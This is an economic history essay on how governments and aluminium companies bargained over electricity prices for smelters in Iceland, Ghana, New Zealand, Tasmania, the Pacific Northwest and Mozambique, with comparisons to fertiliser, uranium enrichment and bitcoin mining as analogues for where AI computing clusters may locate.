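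Landsvirkjun was soon calculating another price, as its working paper *Some additional aspects regarding a new energy price to ISAL* (1977) shows. In 1982 the smelter was still paying only 6.45 mills. The government pressed for a large increase, and Alusuisse threatened to close the plant. In 1984 they compromised by tying the power price to the price of aluminium, with a minimum that was 12.5 mills in 1994.

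That was about four times the original 3 mills, but American consumer prices also roughly quadrupled between 1969 and 1994, so in real terms Iceland had done little more than recover its original price. The dispute may also have prevented an expansion. Ragnar Halldórsson, the smelter's chairman, told Skúlason that Alusuisse would otherwise have asked to enlarge the plant in 1982 or 1983.

### The second smelter

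In 1987 Iceland began talks with Atlantal, a group of European aluminium companies that the American company Alumax later joined and led. By October 1990 they had agreed in outline on a smelter that would make about 200,000 tonnes a year, more than twice the output of the existing one. The terms were better for Iceland than in 1966. The companies would pay tax mostly under ordinary Icelandic law, and disputes would go to Icelandic courts or to arbitration under Icelandic law.

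The government again wanted a northern site and was ready to pay part of the extra cost, but the companies chose Keilisnes, near Reykjavík. According to an official estimate from 1986, the harbour, roads, power lines and other supporting works would cost 860 million krónur at Keilisnes and 1,560 million at the northern site. Equipment to remove sulphur dioxide accounted for 630 million of the 700 million difference. The officials had assumed Keilisnes would not need it, because the wind there blows out to sea.

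Nine-tenths of the southern site's cost advantage therefore came from an assumption about pollution rules. Jóhannes Nordal, a leading Icelandic negotiator in both sets of talks, later said that the companies would probably have had to install the same equipment anywhere. But the north had other drawbacks, including protests by farmers, so the companies might have chosen Keilisnes anyway.

The smelter was never built, because the Gulf War delayed the financing in early 1991, then exports from the former Soviet Union pushed down aluminium prices, and banks would not lend. Skúlason concludes that timing can decide whether a deal happens, because companies commit to new smelters only during the short periods when the metal price is rising. Some Icelanders blamed a new government that had held up the talks for about a year in the late 1980s, while prices were still high.

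Landsvirkjun had built a power station at Blanda, partly for new industry, and critics attacked it for producing electricity nobody needed. When the market recovered in 1995 and 1996, the company signed three large industrial contracts in under a year, including one with a new smelter. ENR's *Agreement Expected to Open Way for Iceland Hydro Scheme* reports that Landsvirkjun later planned to spend over $1 billion on dams and a 630-megawatt station to attract an Alcoa plant.

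### How rival hosts bid the price down

Other countries made offers too. Iceland dropped its import duties for the smelter partly because competitors such as Norway and Ghana did not charge them. In the 1980s Brazil made concessions comparable to Hydro-Québec's introductory price of 8 mills, as Peck described in Resources.

A hydropower company can gain from selling at such a price if the water would otherwise run past unused, because nearly all its costs come from building the dam. Skúlason, drawing on Peck, puts the full cost of hydropower at as little as 15 mills, with operating costs about a tenth of the total. At 15 mills, operating costs are about 1.5 mills, so a sale at 8 mills leaves about 6.5 towards paying for the dam.

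The calculation changes if the power company has other customers or must build a new dam to supply the smelter. It then loses 7 mills on every kilowatt-hour it sells at 8 mills. A government may still accept the loss for jobs or regional development, as Quebec did, but its taxpayers or other electricity customers must cover it. Governments with surplus power all faced the same calculation, which helps explain why they matched one another's discounts.

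Nordal said in 1987 that Canada and Venezuela were selling power to industry for less than it cost to produce. Even a country with very low-cost hydropower, such as Iceland, therefore had to set its price against power that other governments were selling at a loss. Nordal thought Iceland could still compete, because its production cost was lower than the prices Canada and Venezuela were offering.

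Quebec's smelter owners continued to bargain after the introductory prices ended. *Resolved for Now* (Bruns, 2014) reports that in 2013 Alcoa announced it would sharply reduce its power use in the province because Hydro-Québec planned to raise prices. The following February it won renewed contracts for its three smelters, two until 2030 and the third until 2036. Alcoa promised to invest $250 million over five years but dropped an earlier plan to modernise one of the plants. The provincial government secured 3,000 existing jobs through the deal.

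### Tying the power price to the metal price

A fixed power price hurts a smelter most when aluminium is cheap, and that is when its owner is most likely to threaten closure. Many contracts therefore set the power price as a percentage of the aluminium price, usually with a minimum and a maximum. Nordal described Iceland as a pioneer of this arrangement, which he said kept either side from gaining or losing too much.

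Suppose a smelter uses 15 megawatt-hours of electricity to make a tonne of aluminium and spends $1,400 a tonne on everything else. Its contract sets the price of a megawatt-hour at 1 per cent of the price of a tonne of aluminium, with a minimum of $15 and a maximum of $25. The last column shows the result if the smelter paid a fixed $20 per megawatt-hour instead.

| Aluminium price per tonne | Linked power price per megawatt-hour | Electricity cost per tonne | Profit per tonne, linked price | Profit per tonne, fixed price |
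|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | $15 (minimum) | $225 | –$225 | –$300 |
| $2,000 | $20 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $2,600 | $25 (maximum) | $375 | $825 | $900 |

The link reduces the smelter's loss by $75 a tonne in the bad year and its profit by the same amount in the good one. The power company earns that much less in the bad year and that much more in the good one, but it owes the same on its dams in both, so it and its lenders need the minimum price. The minimum made a large difference in Iceland. Aluminium rose from about $1,000 to almost $1,500 a tonne in the first half of 1994, but the smelter's power price rose only from 12.5 mills to 12.81. Without the minimum, the formula would probably have produced a price well below 12.5 mills at the start of the year.

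In 1991 an Icelandic critic, Gestsson, argued against tying the power price in a long contract to the price of aluminium. After adjusting for inflation, the metal had averaged $1,822 a tonne in the 1960s and $1,648 in the 1980s, and in 1990 it cost about $200 less than the 1980s average. If the decline continued, Iceland would be selling its power for less and less. Another critic pointed out that in 1990 the smelter made a profit of 44 per cent and Landsvirkjun only 3 per cent. The gap helps to explain why Icelanders suspected they were still selling too cheaply, though a single year proves little because a smelter's profit rises and falls with the metal price.

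Aluminerie Alouette, North America's largest smelter, has a contract with Hydro-Québec that links its power price to the price of aluminium, and the two recently extended it to 2045. According to Bell's *Aluminerie Alouette's Power Move*, the revised formula will give Hydro-Québec more when aluminium sells well without making the smelter pay more in bad years. Electricity cost the smelter about $599 per tonne of metal in 2024, or roughly $40 to $45 per megawatt-hour. Alcoa's smelter at Massena paid about $389 a tonne for hydropower from the same river system, so Quebec's early discounts did not commit it to remaining the cheapest supplier.

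### What strengthened each side before signing

Aluminium companies had the most bargaining power before they built a smelter, when they could still choose another country. They also knew more than governments about the industry and about what other hosts were offering. Iceland, for example, had never negotiated with a foreign company of this kind, and it could not pay for the Búrfell hydroelectric plant without a large customer. Companies knew that they would lose their choice of site once they started to build, so they tried to fix the price of power for decades in advance. They could also spread their smelters among several countries to limit the harm any one power supplier could do.

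Some companies avoided negotiating a power price with an outside supplier by building their own station. *Indonesian Asahan Aluminium Smelter Project* (Siahaan, 1977) describes an agreement that twelve Japanese companies and their government reached with Indonesia after three years of talks. Their joint venture received a 30-year licence to own both a smelter and a 600-megawatt hydropower station on Sumatra. The station added an estimated $271 million to the $485 million cost of the smelter. Indonesia also required that its share in the venture rise from 10 to 25 per cent, that a third of the metal go to Indonesian buyers, and that Indonesians hold three-quarters of the jobs at every level within five years.

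Governments had more bargaining power when they offered something scarce. Few rich, stable countries had large amounts of unused hydropower, and Alumax's chief executive praised Iceland as a place where governments honoured their contracts. Aluminium from Iceland also entered European markets free of the 6 per cent tariff on American metal. In the 1960s the World Bank's condition had also helped Iceland, because accepting Alusuisse's limit of 3.2 mills for power and tax would have meant losing the loan for the dam that the smelter needed.

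Experience helped Iceland less than its officials had hoped. Skúlason finds that the country's bargaining power grew only a little between the two sets of talks, because the companies could still make potential hosts compete. Nordal thought the new power station at Blanda would help, since Iceland could now supply a smelter sooner. A company eager to benefit from rising metal prices might well pay more for earlier supply. But a government loses money every month its power station is idle, which gives it a reason to accept a lower price.

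## Who had the upper hand once the smelter was running?

Ghana spent four decades trying to improve a poor contract, while smelters in New Zealand and Tasmania were still winning concessions long after they opened. These cases don't fit what Raymond Vernon, in the early 1970s, called the obsolescing bargain, in which a host government gains leverage once a company has built its plant. Aluminium companies had asked for power prices fixed for decades to guard against that shift.

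### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In Vernon's argument, a government that wants a project has to offer generous terms at first, because the company can still go elsewhere and nobody knows whether the project will succeed. Once the company builds, its money is sunk. If the project does well, terms that seemed fair given the risk begin to look like a giveaway. Local staff and officials also learn the business, so the government depends less on the company to run it. The government can then demand higher taxes or prices, and the company will usually accept, because a smaller profit is better than abandoning the plant.

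Suppose a tonne of aluminium sells for $1,500, everything except electricity and construction costs $1,100, and the owner needs another $250 a tonne to recover the cost of building the smelter. That leaves $150 for electricity, or $10 per megawatt-hour at 15 megawatt-hours a tonne. An owner who expected to pay more would not build. Once the smelter is standing, the construction money is gone whether it runs or not, so the owner would rather pay up to about $27 per megawatt-hour than close, and the government could more than double the price without losing the smelter.

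This reasoning leaves out the money also sunk in the power station. A government that has dammed a river for one customer may, like Quebec, sell power at a low price rather than not at all. In the example, the two sides could settle anywhere between about $2, the dam's running cost, and $27. If other customers would pay $45, the government should sell to them instead, and no price would suit both the government and the smelter.

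Vernon also allowed for exceptions, such as companies that control the technology or markets a plant depends on. Aluminium companies often controlled both a smelter's alumina supply and the sale of its metal.

### How Kaiser got its terms in Ghana

In 1956, a year before Ghana's independence, an official commission proposed a dam on the Volta River, a bauxite mine, railways, a port and a smelter, at a cost of $600 million. Little happened, because the scheme needed so much money and the outlook for aluminium was poor. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first leader, then turned to the United States. The Eisenhower administration asked Kaiser, an American aluminium and engineering group, to help revive the plan, according to *Corporate Political Activity in Less Developed Countries* (Decker, 2011), a history based largely on Kaiser's papers. The administration did not want Ghana to "go communist", and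 the Soviet Union was already helping Egypt build the Aswan dam.

Kaiser's engineers cut the estimate to $350 million in 1959 by choosing a better dam site, at Akosombo, and leaving out the mine and the railways, so the smelter would import its alumina. Miescher and Tsikata (2009), in *Hydro-Power and the Promise of Modernity and Development in Ghana*, note that many critics saw this compromise as a high point of neocolonialism. Decker replies that by 1956 British officials had apparently given up on using Ghana's own bauxite. Still, the engineers advising Ghana on the dam worked for a sister company of its main customer.

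The World Bank's *Operations Evaluation Report* (1972) describes the bargaining over the power price. The bank thought the smelter should pay at least 3 mills per kilowatt-hour and preferably 3.5. Ghana suggested about 3.25. VALCO, the company that would own the smelter, offered 2.5 and wanted ten years free of income tax. Three of its five founding companies dropped out in 1960 and 1961, and Kaiser considered leaving too. Ghana then settled for 2.625 mills and granted the tax holiday. A ModernGhana article, *Deep silence over Valco subsidy*, puts the bank's recommendation at 4.5 mills, but the bank's own account is the better source.

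The two sides signed in early 1962. The electricity price would hold for 30 years, and VALCO could then renew for another 20 at a price set by a formula. The World Bank had insisted on the formula because the original proposal would have fixed the price for all 50 years. VALCO had to pay in dollars for a minimum amount of electricity each year, whether it used the power or not, and it paid no customs duties. Kaiser owned 90 per cent of VALCO, and Reynolds, another American aluminium company, owned the rest. They supplied the alumina, paid VALCO a fee for smelting it and took the metal. If Ghana had seized the plant, it would have had no alumina to smelt and no customers for the metal.

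Neither Kaiser nor Reynolds risked much money. The smelter cost about $128 million, of which the US Export-Import Bank lent $96 million. The owners put in the other $32 million, which the American government guaranteed against political risks. Ghana paid half of the dam's $196 million cost from its own reserves and borrowed the rest. The lake behind the dam also displaced about 80,000 people.

The lenders also limited what Ghana could do later. Under the World Bank's loan agreement, the Volta River Authority, the state body that ran the dam, could not change VALCO's power price without the bank's consent. This protected Ghana from pressure to lower the price, but also stopped it from raising the price alone. Burnett's critical 1980 magazine article, *Kaiser Shortcircuits Ghanian Development*, reports that the bank could call in all its loans for the Volta project if Ghana changed any of its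 agreements with Kaiser without approval. In December 1961, Nkrumah prepared a speech saying that Ghana might one day take a share in VALCO. After the United States threatened to withdraw, he instead promised not to expropriate the smelter for 30 years.

### What Ghana won back

Decker doubts that Vernon's theory explains what happened next. Kaiser was most influential in Ghana between 1959 and 1963 and lost much of that influence before work on the smelter began in 1965, so the money sunk into the smelter cannot have caused the loss. Decker blames worsening relations between the two governments, which had valued Kaiser as a go-between. This explanation of Kaiser's declining political influence is convincing, but Decker's further claim that the terms of the bargain "never obsolesced" is harder to accept, because Ghana later obtained a higher power price more than once.

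The smelter opened in 1967. Its capacity rose from 110,000 tonnes a year to about 200,000 within ten years, according to UNIDO, the United Nations industrial development agency. The contract obliged the Volta River Authority to supply more power as VALCO expanded, so Ghana had to borrow again for two more generators. In 1970 VALCO paid $5.3 million for electricity, while the authority owed $7 million on its debts. The World Bank still counted the dam as a gain for Ghana's foreign exchange, because hydropower for other customers saved the country another $5.5 million on oil-fired generation.

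Burnett reports that by 1980 Ghana had negotiated the price up to 4.8 mills, almost double the original. But American consumer prices had risen by more than 170 per cent since 1962, so in real terms VALCO was paying about a third less than at the start.

A former Ghanaian official who took part in most of the talks between 1972 and 1977 told Burnett that Kaiser had held out the prospect of an alumina refinery at a crucial moment in the bargaining over electricity, and that Ghana softened its demands as a result. Kaiser and a Japanese partner signed a letter of intent in 1975, studied the idea and dropped it. VALCO's chief executive, Ward Saunders, said that a refinery would need $500 million to $600 million of imported equipment, which Ghana could not afford.

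Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer, took power in a coup at the end of 1981 and promised to control foreign companies more tightly. Multinational Monitor (1982) reported that when VALCO announced an unpopular decision that year, its employees' organisation urged the government to renegotiate contracts like VALCO's and consider nationalisation. In January 1983 the government announced that it would seek to revise the 1962 agreement, according to Graham.

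Talks began in February 1983 and broke down in May. When they resumed in January 1984, drought had brought the lake to its lowest level ever and the smelter had shut completely, as van Hear (1984) describes in *Worker Takeovers Shake Rawlings Government*. Kaiser could therefore no longer use VALCO's best threat, which was to close the plant. But Rawlings's government was also asking the International Monetary Fund and Western donors for help, and it did not want to alarm investors.

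The July 1984 agreement raised the power price but did little to make VALCO use Ghanaian alumina. One clause encouraged it to do so if the alumina became available in commercial quantities at a competitive price. Ghana had no alumina refinery, so Talking Drums (1984), a West African magazine, dismissed the clause as an attempt to blow dust in people's eyes.

Sources disagree about the rate VALCO eventually paid. *The Aluminum Industry in West and Central Africa* (Husband, McMahon and van der Veen, 2009), a World Bank working paper, gives 11 mills for 2002. An article on ModernGhana gives 15 mills around 2000 and mentions a proposed minimum of 19.75 that a new government did not adopt. The price had just kept up with American inflation since 1962 if the ModernGhana figure is right, but had fallen about 30 per cent behind if the World Bank figure is.

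### Other customers and Kaiser's exit

While Ghana argued with Kaiser about the price, other customers in the country increasingly wanted the power that went to the smelter. VALCO used about 70 per cent of Ghana's electricity in 1980 and 45 per cent of the Volta River Authority's supply in 1994. Domestic demand had been growing by more than 8 per cent a year since 1988. *Energy Stalemate* (Malgas, 2008) reports that when the lake fell below its minimum operating level in 1998, some regions had power for only 12 hours a day.

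In 2002 other large users on high-voltage lines paid 45 mills, four times VALCO's price. Husband and colleagues multiply the difference by the electricity VALCO used to get an implicit subsidy of $70 million for that year. The true cost may have been higher, since businesses facing blackouts would probably have paid more than the official rate.

Ghana could not easily change the contract price, but it could reduce the supply when water ran short. The authority cut VALCO's allocation again for 2003 because of drought, and afrol's *Ghana's energy crisis hurts aluminium production* (2003) warned that the dispute might go to court. According to Water Power Magazine, Kaiser protested, and at one point the two sides signed a memorandum promising VALCO firm power from January 2006 that would not depend only on the lake's level. But Kaiser, already bankrupt and under government pressure to pay a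 much higher price, closed the smelter in 2003 and sold its share to Ghana the next year.

Husband and colleagues put the sale price at between $35 million and $100 million, depending on performance, plus Kaiser's liabilities in Ghana. According to a leaked cable from the US Embassy Accra (2004), written when the sale closed, the price was $18.5 million and both sides dropped an arbitration case. The cable's figure is probably closer to what Ghana paid at the time.

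Ghana finally controlled the smelter but still lacked what it needed to run it. When the plant restarted in 2005, Alcoa, which owned the remaining 10 per cent, handled the export sales and led the group that supplied the alumina, according to The Engineer's *$20 million re-start*. Power was the bigger problem. Husband and colleagues estimated that such an old smelter could afford 15 to 25 mills per kilowatt-hour in the long run, while new electricity in Ghana would cost at least 40. The plant ran at about 30 per cent of capacity and shut again in 2007. It later reopened, and Citi Newsroom puts its output at 40,000 tonnes a year, a fifth of its design capacity.

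### Threats to close in New Zealand and Tasmania

The smelter at Tiwai Point, at the southern tip of New Zealand's South Island, opened in 1971, and the government had built the Manapōuri hydropower station to supply it. The smelter uses about 13 per cent of the country's electricity and employs roughly 1,000 people in a thinly populated region. For decades, the power lines could not have carried all of Manapōuri's output north to the cities if the smelter had closed. Its majority owner, the mining company Rio Tinto, could therefore threaten to leave the power station without a customer, even though there was plenty of demand for electricity elsewhere in the country.

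Rio Tinto used that threat repeatedly. In 2013 the government paid the smelter NZ$30 million to help keep it open. Ministers were preparing to sell shares in Meridian, the state power company that ran Manapōuri, and a closure would have lowered the value of the shares. In July 2020 Rio Tinto said it would shut the smelter the following year. Meridian cut its price, and in January 2021 Rio Tinto agreed to stay until the end of 2024. New Zealand's electricity regulator later concluded that the cheap contract had probably raised prices for other customers, because it kept so much power off the wider market.

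By 2024 the balance had changed. The grid operator had strengthened the lines north, so a closure would have stranded less power than before. Rio Tinto signed contracts until 2044 with three power companies, and agreed to cut the smelter's consumption by up to 185 megawatts when the country's lakes are low, in return for payment. Ghana never had an agreed price for curtailment, and each drought there led to a dispute.

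Bell Bay, in northern Tasmania, is Australia's oldest smelter. The federal and state governments built it in the 1950s, and Rio Tinto now owns it. It uses roughly a quarter of Tasmania's electricity, which it buys from state-owned Hydro Tasmania. As its long-term contract neared its end in 2025, Rio Tinto argued that the plant could not survive without a competitive price. A power deal followed in 2026, along with public money. Tasmania can also sell electricity to the Australian mainland through a cable that opened in 2006, but those sales don't provide jobs in the Tamar Valley, where the smelter stands.

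Vernon's theory would predict the opposite, since the money to build Bell Bay was sunk seventy years ago. But an old smelter has to be repaired and modernised, and each time it needs a large new investment, its owner can choose again whether to spend the money there or in another country, much as it could before the plant was built. Sunk investment weakens a company's bargaining position only while the plant has years of useful life left, and AI chips have a shorter useful life than a line of smelting pots.

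### How the Pacific Northwest smelters lost their power

Ten smelters in Washington, Oregon and Montana once had about 40 per cent of American capacity. Most bought cheap electricity from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the output of the Columbia River dams. By law, public utilities had first claim on that power. There was enough for everyone until demand grew in the 1970s, when the aluminium companies risked losing their supply. In 1980 Congress passed a law that gave them new 20-year contracts at a higher price.

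Bonneville's prices then rose severalfold, partly because it had to pay for nuclear plants that were never finished. By the mid-1980s it had more power than it could sell, so it needed the smelters again. In 1986 it offered them a price linked to the price of aluminium. Although the plants stayed in place, the companies' bargaining power rose and fell with the region's power surplus.

In 2000 and 2001, a power crisis in California drove wholesale prices in the western states to hundreds of dollars per megawatt-hour. Several smelters had contracts that let them buy electricity at around $25 and resell it. At a market price of $200, an owner could make $175 on each megawatt-hour, or more than $2,600 on the power needed for one tonne of aluminium, which sold for about $1,500. Owners shut down smelters and sold the power instead.

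Kaiser, which was then fighting Ghana over VALCO's supply, earned hundreds of millions of dollars in this way from its smelters in Washington State. Bonneville officials and the steelworkers' union objected that a private company was profiting from cheap public power meant to support jobs. Bonneville also paid some smelters to stay closed so it would not have to buy expensive electricity for them.

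The resale profits came from contracts that were about to expire. Once those contracts expired, the companies had to compete with households, public utilities and other industries for power, and they had lost much of the political support that the jobs had given them. Most of the smelters never reopened. The last one, Alcoa's Intalco plant near the Canadian border, stopped production in 2020. An investor that wanted to restart it could not agree on a power contract with Bonneville, and Alcoa announced in 2023 that the plant would close permanently.

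### Mozal and the end of South Africa's surplus

The Mozal smelter, near Maputo, the capital of Mozambique, opened in 2000. It exists because South Africa's state power company, Eskom, overestimated demand in the 1980s, built too many power stations, and offered long, cheap contracts to use up the surplus. Husband and colleagues explain that Mozambique exported 60 per cent of the output of its Cahora Bassa dam to Eskom, which in effect sold a large part of it back to Mozal. Mozambique's government owned only 3.9 per cent of the smelter and did not set its power price.

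South Africa's power surplus disappeared in the 2000s. Mozal's contract protected it until March 2026, by which time the government, the dam's operator and Eskom had to agree on new terms with South32, the Australian company that was by then the smelter's majority owner. In 2025 South32 warned that it might have to close the plant, and it cut maintenance and wrote down the plant's value. The talks did not produce a price it would accept, and in December 2025 it announced that it would mothball Mozal when the contract ended.

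The smelter directly employed about 1,100 people and was one of Mozambique's largest exporters, so the government had at least as much reason to save it as New Zealand had to save Tiwai Point. But most of the cost of a cheaper contract would have fallen on Eskom and the dam's operator, which had other uses for the power. A threat to close works best on a government that wants the jobs and can order a lower price.

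### Jobs, contracts and governments at home

Governments often paid far more for smelter jobs than the jobs were worth. Husband and colleagues estimate that in a typical year Ghana's VALCO smelter supported 2,880 jobs, including those at suppliers and other businesses, and received a power subsidy of at least $81.5 million. They report the subsidy as $2,830 per job, but their figures work out to about $28,300, more than fifty times the country's average income. The estimate leaves out tax revenue from the smelter, but that revenue would have to be very large to change this conclusion. In Tasmania and southern New Zealand, the workers lived in one place and could vote there, while the cost was spread thinly over every electricity customer.

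Long contracts delayed the shift in bargaining power to electricity suppliers but seldom prevented it. VALCO, the Pacific Northwest smelters and Mozal all kept electricity prices well below what other customers would pay, but all eventually lost their supply. Ghana acted before its contract expired because the lake was low, while Bonneville and Eskom could wait for theirs to end. Contract length therefore mattered most to companies that signed just before electricity became scarce.

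Support from a company's home government made the largest difference in Ghana. Pillsbury, an American flour company, invested there at the same time as Kaiser, but without a president, the Export-Import Bank and the World Bank behind its contract. In 1962 it found that the Ghanaian government soon went back on its promises. When Ghana sharply raised personal income tax in 1963, Kaiser obtained a confidential arrangement for its employees, and British companies that asked to see it were refused.

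## Did other power-hungry industries follow the same pattern?

Aluminium smelting differs from AI in ways that could undermine the comparison. Smelters still use a process invented in 1886, while AI hardware changes almost every year. Governments wanted aluminium for aircraft but seldom tried to keep other countries from making it, and companies can't ship a line of pots abroad. Three other industries that use a lot of electricity are closer to AI on these points. A new process changed where companies made nitrogen fertiliser, governments insisted on controlling uranium enrichment, and bitcoin miners use computers that they can move in a shipping container.

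A case is useful evidence for a forecast only if it could have turned out differently. Because it would be easy to pick three industries that happen to fit, it helps to ask what would have happened in each one if the forecast had been wrong.

### Nitrogen fertiliser at Norwegian waterfalls

Crops need nitrogen in a form they can absorb, and around 1900 much of the world's supply came from nitrate mines in Chile. In 1903 the Norwegian physicist Kristian Birkeland and the engineer Sam Eyde found a way to make nitrate from air by blowing it through an electric arc, which combined some of its nitrogen and oxygen. Water turned the resulting gas into nitric acid, and limestone turned the acid into fertiliser.

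Eyde bought the Rjukan waterfall, high in the mountains of southern Norway, before deciding what to make there. Aluminium was one option, according to *Energy history*, published by Hydro, the company he founded with Birkeland. But ships and trains would have had to bring the raw material a very long way, to a valley without a port or proper roads, whereas the air used to make nitrogen fertiliser was already there.

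The German chemical company BASF, which had its own arc furnace, agreed in 1906 to pay for half of the Rjukan development. According to Hydro's *1906*, BASF came to Norway because the large amount of electricity it needed would be cheapest there. The Vemork power station, then the largest in the world, opened at Rjukan in 1911 with a capacity of 108 megawatts. By the end of that year, Hydro needed 188,000 horsepower, or about 140 megawatts, to make nitric acid. It had invested 100 million kroner in the region, as much as the Norwegian state's annual budget.

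BASF sold most of its shares in the project to Hydro that September, after its furnaces had performed worse than expected and the project had gone over budget. BASF was also developing a rival method, the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia. The first Haber-Bosch plant opened in 1913 at Oppau, next to BASF's main works in Germany.

*From the Birkeland–Eyde process towards energy-efficient plasma-based NOX synthesis* (Rouwenhorst, Jardali and colleagues, 2021) gives figures that work out to 48 to 62 megawatt-hours per tonne of nitrogen for the arc process and 10 to 12 for a modern Haber-Bosch plant. The gap was smaller in 1913 because the first Haber-Bosch plants were less efficient than today's. But Haber-Bosch could also get most of its energy from coal, and later from natural gas, so a fertiliser company no longer needed hydropower.

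Hydro spent years trying to save the arc process. It had cheap hydropower and a research centre built for 30 to 50 people, while the German companies that merged into IG Farben in 1925, BASF among them, employed about 3,700 in research. In 1927 Hydro gave up and adopted the German process. Equinor (2005), the Norwegian oil company, describes the deal as a rescue in which IG Farben received 25 per cent of Hydro's shares. According to Hydro, IG Farben was making more than five times as much ammonia as Hydro by the early 1930s.

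Rjukan lost its advantage much more slowly. Hydro kept making ammonia there because it could use the hydropower to make hydrogen from water, and it sent the ammonia to a new fertiliser works at Herøya, on the coast. In the 1960s oil became a cheaper source of hydrogen. Hydro then got permission for a power line from Rjukan to Herøya, so that even the electricity could be used outside the valley. Ammonia production at Rjukan ended in 1988, and within a few years the company's workforce there had fallen from 1,760 to 530. Norway's rivers could still generate power, and Hydro now uses much of its hydropower to make aluminium.

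This history supports the prediction that an industry goes where power is cheapest, but only while it needs the power. BASF had little reason besides cheap electricity to put its arc furnaces in a Norwegian valley instead of at home, near its chemists and customers. The industry's centre moved to Germany once a process that ran on coal made cheap electricity unnecessary.

AI developers also find ways to do the same work with less electricity, but they can't replace the electricity with coal, and they have so far used the efficiency gains to train larger models. Sites with cheap power would lose their appeal, as Rjukan did, only if the total electricity needed for a leading model fell sharply.

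### Uranium enrichment beside its own power stations

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form most reactors and bombs depend on. Most power reactors need about 4 per cent and a bomb about 90, so an enrichment plant has to separate two almost identical kinds of atom. In gaseous diffusion, the first method used on a large scale, compressors push a uranium gas through membranes with microscopic holes. The lighter molecules get through slightly more easily.

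One diffusion pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of 1.0043 at best. Enriching uranium from 0.7 to 4 per cent uranium-235 therefore takes at least 400 successive passes, and reaching 90 per cent takes more than 1,600. Real plants needed more passes than this, and every pass needed compressors, which is why diffusion used so much electricity.

The United States built its first diffusion plant, K-25, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. The army wanted a thinly populated place far from the coast, with water and plenty of electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, had dams nearby. The plant also got its own coal-fired station of about 240 megawatts, because a power interruption could disrupt the whole chain of membranes.

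The government built two more plants during the Cold War. In 1950 it chose a former munitions works near Paducah, Kentucky, from a list of eight sites for the first, which opened in 1952. At its peak the Paducah plant drew 3,040 megawatts, about two and a half times the planned capacity of the Stargate campus at Abilene. The government built the second near Portsmouth, Ohio, between 1952 and 1956. A group of electricity companies set up a joint company in 1952 to supply the Portsmouth plant, and by 1955 two new coal-fired stations were running, with a combined capacity of about 2,400 megawatts.

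Portsmouth stopped enriching uranium in 2001, but both of its coal stations still run. In 2019 an Ohio law made the state's electricity customers help cover the stations' losses. When a big industrial plant brings a power station with it, towns and electricity customers can be left paying for the station long after the plant has gone.

France followed the American approach because it wanted a nuclear fuel supply that did not depend on the United States. It set up Eurodif with Belgium, Italy and Spain, and Eurodif's diffusion plant opened in 1979 at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley. Four reactors with a combined capacity of 3,660 megawatts were built next to the plant, which needed the power from about three of them at full output.

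Eurodif's partners paid for a plant in France, but one of them, Iran, received no uranium from it. Iran acquired a 10 per cent interest in the mid-1970s and lent about $1 billion for construction. After the revolution of 1979, Iran cancelled its order and later asked for the uranium, which France refused to deliver. The two governments settled the dispute in 1991, with France repaying the loan. A country that helps to finance an AI cluster abroad could have the same problem if it needs the host's permission to use the machines.

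Uranium enrichment supports the prediction that government permission comes first and electricity second. The American government would not let the technology leave the country, so it compared power supplies only among American sites. If the cheapest power had decided the location, a diffusion plant would probably have gone to Quebec, where aluminium companies were already using some of the world's cheapest hydropower. Nobody built one there, although Canada had been a partner in the wartime bomb project. Britain, which lost access to American nuclear secrets in 1946, built its own plant in Cheshire and ran it on more expensive British electricity.

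Centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning the gas at high speed, use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion does. Even so, France closed its old diffusion plant in 2012 and replaced it with centrifuges at the same site. In the United States, one company has installed centrifuges at the Portsmouth site, and in January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded another company $900 million to enrich uranium at Paducah. This suggests that power was not what kept enrichment in place, because the industry could otherwise have moved as freely as fertiliser did.

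American policy was less consistent than this suggests. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, diluted for power reactors so that it could not be reused in weapons. American power companies came to rely on this fuel while the country's own plants declined, and the Paducah plant closed in 2013. Congress did not ban Russian uranium imports until 2024, and it allowed exemptions until 2028. Governments accept a higher price for home production when they fear losing their supply, a fear that eases when relations are good.

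The comparison with AI is also limited because the US government owned the American diffusion plants and chose their sites, while private companies choose where to put AI clusters and already build some of them abroad. The government can use export licences for chips to block a site, but not to make a company build elsewhere.

### Bitcoin mining before China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that rapidly guess numbers. The first miner to find a number that fits the network's rules earns bitcoin, so a miner's income depends on its share of the network's total guessing speed, known as the hash rate. A mine needs electricity and a modest internet connection, but it doesn't need to import ore or be near customers.

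The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2025 survey, the *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, found that electricity made up more than 80 per cent of Bitcoin miners' cash operating costs. The typical miner paid $45 per megawatt-hour. In December 2025 the Bitcoin network was using electricity at a rate of about 190 million megawatt-hours a year, according to a preliminary Cambridge estimate reported in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. That is a constant draw of almost 22,000 megawatts, enough to run more than seventeen aluminium smelters that each produce 750,000 tonnes a year.

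Bitcoin miners followed cheap power more closely than any aluminium company could. In September 2019 China had 75.5 per cent of Bitcoin's global hash rate, and its miners moved their machines between provinces with the seasons. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that the province of Sichuan had 15 per cent of Chinese mining at the start of the 2020 rainy season and 61 per cent at its peak, when hydropower was abundant and cheap. Over the same months, the share in Xinjiang, where miners used mostly coal power, fell from 55 per cent to under 10 per cent.

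Miners paid to truck thousands of computers across China and lost income while the machines were off, so even small differences in the price of power must have mattered to them. This is the best evidence in any of the three industries for the prediction that computing goes where power is cheapest.

### Where the machines went after the ban

In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining, which it presented as a way to control financial risk. The network's hash rate fell by 38 per cent in June. The table shows each country's share before and after the crackdown, using Cambridge data reported by Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, and in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

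| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The American and Kazakh shares roughly doubled in four months, but this overstates how many machines arrived there. If every Chinese miner had switched off and nobody else had added any computers, the American share would still have risen to 31 per cent and the Kazakh share to 15 per cent.

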